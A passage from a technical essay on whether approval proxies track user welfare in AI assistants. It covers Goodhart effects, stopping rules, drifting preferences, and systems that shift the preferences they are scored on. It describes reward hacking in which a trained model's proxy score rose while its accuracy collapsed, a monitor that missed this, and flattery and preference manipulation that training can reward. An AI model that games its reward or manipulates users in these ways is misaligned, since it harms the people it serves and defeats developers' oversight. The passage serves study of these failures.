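score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

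Amudala simulated experiments from two public datasets. For the best proxy, fragility was 13% in an advertising dataset and 68% in data from a video app. The proxy still led to the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of 30 video experiments.

Those decisions are weak evidence for the proxy. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones, and the proxy approved every change. A company that approved everything without looking at any data would have done equally well. The advertising experiments were also random slices of one trial, so they all tested the same treatment.

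The fragility rate has a more basic problem, because it compares a group's proxy effect with the long-term effect on everyone, not on that group. Suppose a warmer assistant raises all users' approval by two points, but raises welfare by one point for 80% of them and lowers it by one point for the other 20%, who rely on it for medical questions. Overall welfare rises by 0.6 points, so neither group counts as fragile, even though approval rose in the second group while its welfare fell. If approval had fallen in that group, correctly indicating harm, the group would have counted as fragile.

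Amudala defends the comparison as the one a company faces when it makes a single decision for everybody. To protect particular groups, a developer should compare the effects on approval and welfare within each group. This takes more data, because estimates for small groups are noisy and some will have the wrong sign by chance. PROXIMA doesn't correct for the number of groups it checks.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

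Methods that pool experiments rely on old experiments being informative about new ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when conditions change a lot, because it treats every experiment as a draw from the same distribution. Suppose the true slope falls from 0.33 to 0.10, and the developer has 80 experiments from before the change and 20 from after it. If the effects on the proxy vary by the same amount in both periods, the pooled slope is about 0.29, almost three times the current value.

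Using only recent experiments, or discounting older ones, reduces this error but leaves less data. If the measured correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.19 to 0.40 with 300 experiments and about −0.16 to 0.66 with 20. With only 20 experiments, the developer can't be sure that the link is positive. Correcting for noise adds uncertainty.

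The estimate is also always somewhat out of date, because an experiment can't contribute until its long-term outcome has been measured. If the outcome takes six months and the developer uses a year's worth of completed experiments, those experiments began 12 months ago on average. A shorter-term outcome reduces the delay but may miss harms that take longer to appear.

A developer can repeat an old experiment to tell whether the link has drifted or the developer has just been testing different things. When users stop checking answers in the earlier example, the welfare gained per point of approval falls from 0.75 to 0.35 for warmth but rises from 1.33 to 1.6 for accuracy. If experiments vary warmth and accuracy equally and independently, the pooled slope falls only from 0.96 to 0.80, so repeating the warmth experiment would show the problem much more clearly.

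A developer can also check the slope by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for months while everyone else receives updates, then comparing the two groups' approval and welfare. If the updates raised approval by four points, a slope of 0.33 predicts that welfare rose by about 1.3 points. If the measured rise is only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.3, the old slope doesn't hold for these updates.

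A holdout measures the combined effect of every update, so it can't show which one caused the shortfall or whether the link between proxy and welfare has drifted. It also withholds improvements from some users, and the comparison becomes unreliable if more people leave one group than the other.

Another way to keep learning is to continue randomising after choosing a policy. In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data and each time worked out the best offer for each subscriber. An offer that came out best in 70% of the samples had a 70% chance of going to that subscriber, so they still occasionally tried offers that looked worse. With an assistant, this means giving some people a version the developer believes is probably worse for them, which is harder to justify when the possible harm is more serious than a missed discount.

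Long experiments are expensive even for large companies. The two WeChat experiments were the only long-term tests of a single change that WeChat Search ran during the study period. An AI developer with so few experiments could use them to check a prediction, but not to estimate how the link between proxy and welfare varies between kinds of change or how fast it drifts.

### Choosing the long-term outcome

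Every method here needs a measured long-term outcome, which may itself be a poor measure of welfare. The studies used outcomes such as subscription revenue and the number of days a week people searched, which matter to a business but show little about whether its customers are better off. An AI developer that used renewals as its outcome would learn how approval relates to renewals, not to welfare.

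Wellbeing questionnaires and later regret are closer to welfare but are still proxies. In Chou's method, larger experiments put more weight on the measured outcome, even if the proxy is the better guide to welfare. A developer can at least repeat the analysis with several outcomes. If changes that raise approval also raise renewals but leave people with more regrets, the estimated link depends on which outcome the developer chose, and more experiments of the same kind won't show which one to trust.

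## The angle between proxy and welfare, and how far to optimise

Experiments can estimate how much welfare rose when past changes to an assistant raised approval. The developer still has to decide how much further to raise approval, and the past relationship between approval and welfare may not hold, because people and the assistant both change.

### Approval and welfare as directions

In the example of warmth and accuracy, every change to the assistant is an arrow with two components. Approval rises fastest along its own weights, (0.8, 0.6), so a unit step in that direction adds 0.8 units of warmth and 0.6 of accuracy. If the welfare weights are (0.6, 0.8), the step changes welfare by

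0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Both sets of weights are vectors of length one, so this number is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 16°. A unit step can raise welfare by at most 1, so optimising approval here gains 96% as much welfare as optimising welfare directly.

Now suppose the proxy stays fixed while welfare moves. Users start turning to the warm assistant instead of their friends, so that extra warmth does slight harm and later serious harm:

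| Welfare weights (warmth, accuracy) | Angle to approval | Welfare gained per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 16° | 0.96 |
| (−0.28, 0.96) | 69° | 0.352 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 106° | −0.28 |

Approval rises by 1 in every row. Small angles reduce the welfare gain only slightly, and at 30° the developer still gets 87% of the possible gain. The gain falls from 50% at 60° to nothing at 90°, and beyond 90° raising approval reduces welfare.

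The angle depends on the units. If the developer measured accuracy in units twice as large, the approval weights would become (0.8, 1.2) and the welfare weights in the last row (−0.8, 1.2). A step along the new approval weights adds much more accuracy per unit of warmth and raises welfare. So the angle predicts the effect of training only if the units reflect how easily training changes each quality. The variation among the assistant's own answers is a suitable scale.

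### The covariance identity

When training uses a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(b × proxy), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength of optimisation, b, is 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty. At b = 0 the policy is the reference model, and a larger b shifts more probability towards answers with high proxy scores.

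Write p for the reference probability of an answer, A for its proxy score and W for its effect on welfare. Expected welfare at strength b is

E_b[W] = Σ p·W·exp(bA) / Σ p·exp(bA)

with both sums running over all possible answers to a request. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

rate of change of E_b[W] = E_b[W × A] − E_b[W] × E_b[A] = Cov_b(W, A)

Raising b slightly therefore helps people if, under the current policy, answers with higher scores also tend to do them more good. Replacing W with A gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the average score never falls as b rises. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same identity to show that a proxy can improve while true value stalls or declines only when the covariance between the two is zero or negative.

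If warmth and accuracy vary independently among the answers, each with a variance of 1, the covariance equals the gain per unit step in the table. But training changes those variances. With welfare weights of (−0.28, 0.96), the covariance is

−0.224 × variance of warmth + 0.576 × variance of accuracy

which is 0.352 when both variances are 1. Suppose training has made nearly all answers accurate, so that the variance of accuracy falls to 0.25. The covariance is then −0.08, and further optimisation does harm although nobody's needs have changed.

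An example with three possible answers shows how welfare changes as optimisation increases. A plain answer scores 0 on the proxy and has no effect on welfare. A useful answer scores 1 and raises welfare by 1. A flattering answer scores 2 and lowers welfare by 1. The reference model gives the plain answer 60% of the time, the useful one 38% and the flattering one 2%.

| Strength b | Useful answers | Flattering answers | Average proxy | Average welfare | Covariance |
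|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 58% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 62% | 24% | 1.11 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 47% | 49% | 1.46 | −0.03 | −0.48 |

As optimisation gets stronger, welfare rises while useful answers replace plain ones, then falls as flattering answers replace useful ones. Welfare peaks at an optimisation strength of about 1.15, where the covariance between proxy and welfare is zero.

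The optimisation strength that maximises welfare changes when users change. If users begin to act on flattery, so that a flattering answer lowers welfare by 4 instead of 1, the best strength drops to about 0.4. A policy tuned to the old best strength would then give an average welfare of 0.20, compared with 0.32 at the new best strength and 0.30 from the reference model with no optimisation.

### Measuring the covariance

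To estimate the covariance, the developer needs the score and the welfare effect of each answer in a sample. Pooling all requests would bring back the problem of shared causes. In the earlier example of easy and hard problems, the covariance is 0.04 across all users but zero within each group.

The policy's own randomness offers a way round this. A language model usually picks its answer partly by chance, so among people who send the same request, chance decides who gets which answer. Few requests are identical, but the developer can generate several answers to each one, score them all with the reward model, and show the user one at random. The estimate is then the average, over users, of

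welfare outcome × (score of the answer shown − average score of the answers to that request)

The developer should use the reward model's score here rather than the user's rating, because a user's mood can affect both the rating and the reported outcome. The method needs about 3,100 users to detect a correlation of 0.05 between score and outcome within requests with 80% power.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result that covers the whole gain from optimisation, not just the next small step. For a given request,

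total gain in W = Cov(W, exp(bA) / average of exp(bA))

with the covariance taken under the reference model. A developer can therefore predict the effect of a training run before starting it, using only the reference model's answers. When the researchers predicted gains in a reward model's score this way, fewer than 1,000 answers per request were usually enough.

The estimates settled more slowly when optimisation was strong, because a few high-scoring answers dominated them. In the three-answer example, flattering answers are 2% of the reference model's output but 49% of the policy's at a strength of 3. A sample of 100 answers from the reference model would contain about two flattering ones, so the prediction would depend heavily on chance. Remeasuring the covariance during training avoids this, because each new sample is drawn from the current policy, which produces flattering answers more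 often as training proceeds.

Real training also falls short of the ideal solution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three widely used training algorithms on two tasks, and all three gained substantially less reward than the ideal solution would at the same distance from the reference model. The identity is therefore a better guide to whether more optimisation would help than to how much it would help.

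Errors in the proxy matter more under strong optimisation. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, optimising at strength b multiplies that answer's weight relative to correctly scored ones by exp(b), which is 2.7 at b = 1 and 148 at b = 5. Averaging many reward models removes errors that differ from model to model, but leaves the ones they share. If all the models learned from comparisons made before preferences changed, they share the error this causes, so averaging offers little protection against drift.

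### A rolling correlation as an alarm

A simpler way to monitor the proxy is to track its correlation with the outcome over the most recent answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The outcome was a separate score, not used in training, of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

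The average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the correlation over windows of 128 answers stayed around zero and ended at −0.020. Accuracy on test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most of the model's answers grew to the length limit, and the share that gave a properly stated yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%.

The correlation correctly showed that the proxy was unrelated to correctness, but it gave no sign of a collapse because missing answers scored zero. Before training, the model was right on 50% of test questions and wrong on 40%, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about 0.04. The average changed very little, even though the model no longer answered most questions. Someone who needed an answer would consider that a large change, so what the monitor can detect depends on how the developer scores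 the outcome.

Sahoo and Shenk also built a warning score from the same surface features as the proxy. Training pushed the score close to its maximum for nearly every answer, right or wrong, which made it useless as a warning. A monitor needs a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on the proxy. The experiment used one model and one training run, so the size of the collapse may differ in other models or runs.

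Short windows are also noisy. With 128 answers, a true correlation of zero will usually produce measured values between about −0.17 and 0.17. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 would be hard to confirm from one window, so the tests for gradual drift described earlier suit a series of these measurements better than a fixed threshold does.

### Why a proxy can help and then harm

In the three-answer example, harm came from an answer that the proxy overrated. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that harm can also come from the limits on what a policy can do, even when the angle between proxy and true reward stays fixed.

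They study environments with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward are both directions in this space. They measure the angle between the two directions after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

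A policy that starts inside the shape can move straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two is below 90°. Once the policy reaches a side, it can only raise the proxy further by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

The assistant can illustrate this if it has limits too. Suppose accuracy can rise by at most 0.6 units and can't fall below its starting level, and the total rise in warmth and accuracy can't exceed 2 units. Optimising approval then has three stages:

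| Stage | Warmth and accuracy at the end | Approval gained per unit of distance | Welfare with weights (0.6, 0.8) | Welfare with weights (−0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Only warmth rises | (1.4, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| Warmth replaces accuracy | (2.0, 0) | 0.14 | 1.20 | −0.56 |

With the original welfare weights, welfare rises through the first two stages and falls in the last, when the assistant trades accuracy for warmth one for one. Approval rises throughout, but the gain per unit of distance shrinks with each stage. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this gain always shrinks when a policy follows the steepest path up the proxy. The risk of harm grows as the path bends further from the proxy's direction.

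### A rule for stopping

The slowing of the proxy gives the developer a signal that doesn't require knowing the true reward exactly. It requires only a bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy gained / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

The sine comes from adding two angles. If a step points at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos(φ). The true reward may lie up to θ from the proxy, on the side away from the step, so its angle to the step can be as large as φ + θ. The step can lower the true reward if that sum exceeds 90°, which for angles up to 90° is equivalent to cos(φ) < sin(θ).

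In the example, the proxy's direction has length one and the original angle is 16°, whose sine is 0.28. The first two stages gain 1.00 and 0.80 per unit of distance, both above 0.28, so the developer continues. The last stage would gain 0.14, which is below 0.28, so the developer stops at (1.4, 0.6), where welfare peaks at 1.32.

To see how often such peaks occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, decision trees and random environments, each with a true reward and proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The fall tended to grow with the angle and shrink when the agent cared less about the distant future. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often reward models trained on human preferences fail this way.

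The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but average losses of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to about 44% in a grid bordered by a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the bound would fall, even if most of them, including the true one, would still rise. Losses were small when the angle was small. In the random environments the median loss was close to zero, so the average there reflects a minority of cases where the rule stopped far too early.

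### When the bound is out of date

The rule protects people only if the bound is at least as large as the true angle. Karwowski and colleagues note that if the bound is too small, the result can in the worst case be as bad as having no stopping rule. An overly large bound only makes the developer stop sooner than necessary.

Suppose the developer measured the angle at 16°, and the welfare weights have since moved to (−0.28, 0.96). The old bound still allows the second stage, because the approval gained per unit of distance, 0.80, is well above the sine of 16°, 0.28. But extra warmth now reduces welfare, which falls from 0.35 to 0.18 before the developer stops. The new angle is 69°, with a sine of 0.94, so an up-to-date bound would have stopped the policy at the end of the first stage. The developer watches approval gained per unit of distance, which is the same whether or not the weights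 have moved.

If the welfare weights reach (−0.8, 0.6), which is 106° from the proxy, even the first stage does harm. The formula would wrongly allow that stage, although the paper states it for angles up to 180°. The sine falls beyond 90°, so the threshold at 106° is 0.96, and the first stage is at 1.00. A developer who can't rule out an angle above 90° therefore can't treat any step along the proxy as safe.

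One remedy is to let the bound grow with the age of the measurement. Suppose the developer measured 16°, allows 10° for measurement error, and expects the angle to grow by no more than 3° a month. After about nine months the bound reaches 53°, which has a sine of 0.80, so the rule no longer permits the second stage without a new measurement. The developer would have to estimate the monthly allowance from repeated experiments, and a sudden change could exceed it.

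Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a method that measures the angle during training. Whenever the rule would halt training, the developer uses a costly but reliable evaluation, such as expert judgement, to get a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, then continues. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if the evaluations become ever more accurate. The proof assumes that the true reward is fixed. If the welfare target keeps moving, old evaluations go out of date as new ones come in, so the error may never shrink to zero and the developer may have to stop short of the best policy.

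### Updating an incomplete proxy

A proxy may also leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world in which a person values several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, it has driven every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those attributes could have gone towards the proxy.

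Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 2, 3, 6 and 7, for a total of 18, and optimises only revenue and quality. The total can rise as far as 20, with all four at 5. But if the system continues until revenue and quality can't go any higher, those two reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

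Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any given level. The conditions are, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

The philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that these conditions don't guarantee harm when an attribute can't fall below some minimum. In its example, someone values happiness and beauty equally, and a machine maximises only happiness. If the person starts with 2 units of each, they end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than where they started. If they start with 3 units of each, the same end point is worse than the start. The paper also objects that the conditions exclude any measure of value that can't fall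 without limit, though a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things get. The safer conclusion is that a fixed proxy may eventually do harm, depending on the starting point and on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

Regularly updating the proxy can prevent the harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can replace the proxy at fixed intervals or switch the machine off. Each new proxy should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current level. The proxy should therefore start with revenue and quality, whose sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.17, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for the other two attributes. If revenue later rises above diversity, diversity becomes more sensitive than revenue and should replace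 it in the proxy.

The guarantee of improvement has demanding assumptions:

- The machine must be efficient, so that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If it can simply waste resources, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once.
- It must not move far between updates, because each proxy is reliable only near the state for which the person chose it.
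- The person must know how much each attribute currently matters, and the machine must not interfere with updates.

Guaranteed progress stops once the attributes in the proxy are as sensitive as the most sensitive one outside it. In theory, the person can still reach the best possible state by combining updates with a machine that leaves all omitted attributes unchanged. Developers don't know how to build such a machine when the list of attributes is large and partly unknown.

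In this model the person's values never change, so the proxy needs updating only because the machine has changed the world. If values also drift, the proxy can go out of date even when the machine does nothing. The developer then has to set the time between updates by whichever changes faster, the world or the person's values. More frequent measurement helps with drifting values, but slower optimisation doesn't.

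### Impact vectors

After a change, a developer would like to know which measurements to repeat. A framework from August 2026 separates them neatly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider requests with two possible answers. For each, let α be the difference between the answers' features, such as warmth and accuracy. A model with weights θ picks the first answer with probability σ(α · θ). Its impact vector is

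ψ = average over requests of α × (σ(α · θ) − 1/2)

ψ measures how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum, over all features, of the person's own weight on each feature times its value in ψ. The gain per unit step is calculated the same way, but with the proxy's direction in place of ψ.

Suppose an assistant gives warmth a weight of 0.8 and accuracy a weight of 0.6. In half of all requests, the first answer is one unit warmer and one unit less accurate than the second, and the assistant picks it 55% of the time. In the other half, the first answer is one unit better on both, and the assistant picks it 80% of the time. Compared with choosing at random, the assistant's choices add an average of about 0.18 units of warmth and 0.13 of accuracy per request, so the impact vector is about (0.18, 0.13). A person with weights (0.6, 0.8)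 gains about 0.21 per request.

If that person's weights move to (−0.28, 0.96), the gain falls to 0.07. The developer needs new weights for the person, but the impact vector is still correct. If instead trade-off requests grow from half of all requests to 90%, the impact vector becomes (0.08, −0.01) and the gain falls to 0.03, even though the person's weights haven't changed. The developer needs only a new sample of requests, which is much easier to collect than new preferences.

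| What has changed | Preference weights | Impact vector |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | Estimate again | Keep |
| The mixture of requests | Keep | Calculate again |
| The assistant's own behaviour | Keep | Calculate again |
| People care about a feature not yet included | Estimate again with the new feature | Calculate again with the new feature |

The last case is the hardest to notice, because developers can't tell from the existing features what is missing. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only to the extent that the features capture what people care about. They also assume that the developer knows at least roughly what the mixture of requests is.

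Welfare here means the satisfaction of preferences inferred from people's choices, so flattery that users choose counts as a benefit even if it harms them. To measure how well people's lives go, a developer would have to replace the preference weights with welfare weights from experiments.

The set of achievable impact vectors is again a polytope, and the policy that is best for the average person sits at one of its corners or along an edge. A gradual change in average preferences therefore often leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, that policy always picks the warmer answer in a trade-off as long as warmth has more weight than accuracy. Moving the weights from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.75, 0.66) doesn't change the policy, but a further small move past equal weights reverses its choice on every such request. A developer can check which requests are close to such a reversal and collect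 new comparisons for those first.

The framework also lets a developer maximise average welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on 2,387 people's choices about chatbot answers. Maximising the average alone left some of them worse off than random answers would have. Adding the minimum removed those losses but lowered the average somewhat. The guarantee applies to the preferences used in the calculation, so it can fail if those preferences change. In the example with equal shares of requests, a person with weights (0.6, 0.8) is safely above a minimum of zero, but if their weights move to (−0.8, 0.6), their welfare under the same assistant is −0.07.

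## When the system changes the preferences it tracks

The tracking methods described so far assume that people's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the system. But an assistant or recommender can also change them, and then accurate tracking can make matters worse. Suppose a reader with broad interests clicks on half the articles a news service recommends, while a devoted fan of one football team clicks on 80% of articles about that team. The service can get more clicks from the first reader by choosing better articles or by turning that reader into a fan. Either way, its estimate of the reader's preferences stays accurate and its measured performance improves.

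### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

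- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ
- a set of actions, a
- the probabilities of the next s and θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The same action can therefore have several scores, such as one from the person today and another from the person they might become. The model doesn't determine which score counts, so the developer decides by choosing an objective.

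Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state, θ, may still change under this policy, and they call this its natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths θ could take. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

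This definition includes unintended side effects. It also doesn't imply that influence is harmful, since tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change how people think. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a response to this work, argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad.

The baseline can be hard to specify. A news feed has to show something, so in an example with news and clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If a chatbot did nothing, the user might ask a friend, search the web or use a different chatbot, and each could affect their preferences differently.

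### Why scoring by current preferences rewards influence

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His scores depend on his state:

| Action | Original Bob | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

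Suppose the developer scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time:

total = R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later one earns 100, because Bob is now a believer. Over two steps, showing them every time gives 0, and doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap keeps growing. Over ten steps, the two policies score as follows:

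| Policy | By Bob's preferences at each step | By original Bob's preferences | By the believer's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

Better tracking doesn't remove the incentive, since these scores already use Bob's exact preferences at every step. Slower tracking would weaken it. If the scores used Bob's preferences from five steps earlier, the first six conspiracy theories would score −100 each and the last four would score 100 each, for a total of −200. Doing nothing would then score higher over ten steps, and influence would come out ahead only from the fourteenth step.

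One might object that if Bob strongly opposed becoming a believer, his original score should be much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could raise his own scores in response, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. It is also unclear whether a point from one version of a person is worth the same as a point from another.

Another of their examples shows this problem more clearly. A person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but the changed person gives both options higher scores. Over ten steps, constant inaction scores a total of 50, while influencing the person nine times and then doing nothing scores 185. The objective therefore favours a policy that neither version wants. Approval ratings would create the same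 incentive if a system could make its users more generous raters.

### Why scoring by initial preferences can entrench them

The developer could instead score every action by the person's initial preferences. Doing nothing is best if those preferences date from before Bob became a believer. But if the developer collected them while he was a believer, the best policy is always to show him conspiracy theories. If Bob later lost interest, the system would do best to make him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

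Training a reward model once and then optimising for it can lead a system to influence the user's preferences. In one example, a user of a therapy chatbot, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by this initial preference will motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and would score it at −10 per step, but the objective doesn't count his new view.

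### Why retraining may only record the change

Periodic retraining replaces old preferences with new ones, but this may not prevent lock-in if the system caused the new ones, because retraining then makes them the target. Once Bob has become a believer, he will sincerely tell the developer that he wants conspiracy theories. Discounting old comparisons then removes the evidence that he once wanted something else.

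Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they later learn from. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes stable models as fixed points of retraining, meaning that retraining such a model on the data it produces gives the same model again. Bob's example has two such points. A recommender that shows conspiracy theories produces users who want them, and one that never shows them produces users who don't. Each predicts its own users' choices correctly, so its accuracy on new data can't reveal whether it changed their preferences.

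People's requests can change in the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. The effect doesn't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it. Still, a developer who sees requests for comfort increase can't assume that users' lives have become harder, because the assistant may have encouraged them to ask.

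To measure the system's influence, the developer needs people whom the system hasn't affected. The developer could randomly assign some new users to wait several months for access, then give both groups the same comparisons. If only the users with access have changed their choices, the system probably caused the change. Giving the waiting group an older version instead is easier, but it misses any influence that both versions share.

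### How the planning horizon affects influence

The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards a system's objective. Influencing Bob pays only from the third step, so a shorter horizon would remove that incentive. But Carroll and colleagues find that lengthening the horizon can have three effects:

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** If changing someone's mind takes five conversations, a system trained on single conversations can't learn to do it.
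- **Influence has more time to pay off.** An early loss matters less when many later rewards can make up for it.
- **Delayed costs begin to count.** If influence eventually makes the person less satisfied, a longer horizon includes that loss.

All three appear in an example from the paper's appendix. The system earns 1 per step if it does nothing. If it influences the person, it loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. It can't change course after its first action.

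| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | −20 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 24 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person at all. With a longer horizon it can, but doing so benefits the system only when the horizon is six to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore give the system an incentive to influence the person, and extending it to 20 would remove that incentive.

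Clickbait is a real example of influence that works better over a short horizon. It attracts a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could also reward a recommender for building addictive habits, which take time to form.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about long horizons. It covers a finite, deterministic setting in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after the system changes it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than from the original one, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the score by current preferences will change the person.

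This is because causing the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the total gain grows with each step. If influence loses C compared with the best alternative and then gains g more per step, it comes out ahead after about C/g further steps. With Bob, the loss is 110 and the later gain is 90 per step, so influence comes out ahead from the third step. The theorem doesn't formally cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. It also doesn't cover the appendix example, where the gains eventually disappear. The theorem describes the best possible policy, so a system in training may never learn to exert the influence it predicts.

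A short horizon isn't a complete defence, because one answer can change the person who judges it. If the user judges the conspiracy theory after it has persuaded him, the system gets a reward of 100 immediately, so even a system with a horizon of one step is rewarded for influencing him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, training on human feedback can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

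It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole viewing session. This appeared to optimize only one step ahead, but session length also depends on the videos that follow. A developer might repeatedly collect sessions from the latest recommender, retrain the predictor on them, and have the recommender choose the videos with the best new predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method, which converges to the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, poor predictions, changing conditions and rules that add variety may weaken the effect.

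The horizon of such a system is therefore about as long as that of the measure it optimises. This makes it harder to use later outcomes to correct for misleading first impressions. Training an assistant on users' regret after a month would penalise advice that turns out badly, but it could also reward the assistant for changing what users regret.

### A recommender simulation with and without a penalty

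Before deploying a recommender, a developer could try to predict how it will change users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a way to do this on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction, and all users started near 130°. At each step, they saw a selection of items and tended to choose those that suited them. Their preferences then shifted towards ones that would be easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see.

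The researchers made users' choices most predictable for preferences around 80° and 270°. A recommender could get more engagement from users with those preferences, so it had an incentive to shift users' preferences toward those angles.

To learn how preferences change, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. The network predicts a user's next preferences from what the user has seen and chosen. Since real records wouldn't include preferences, a formula converts the predicted preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network so that these match the recorded choices.

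The network can then forecast the effect of a new recommender. It predicts a user's preferences, the new recommender selects some items, and the formula simulates the user's choice among them. The simulation adds this step to the user's history and repeats the process.

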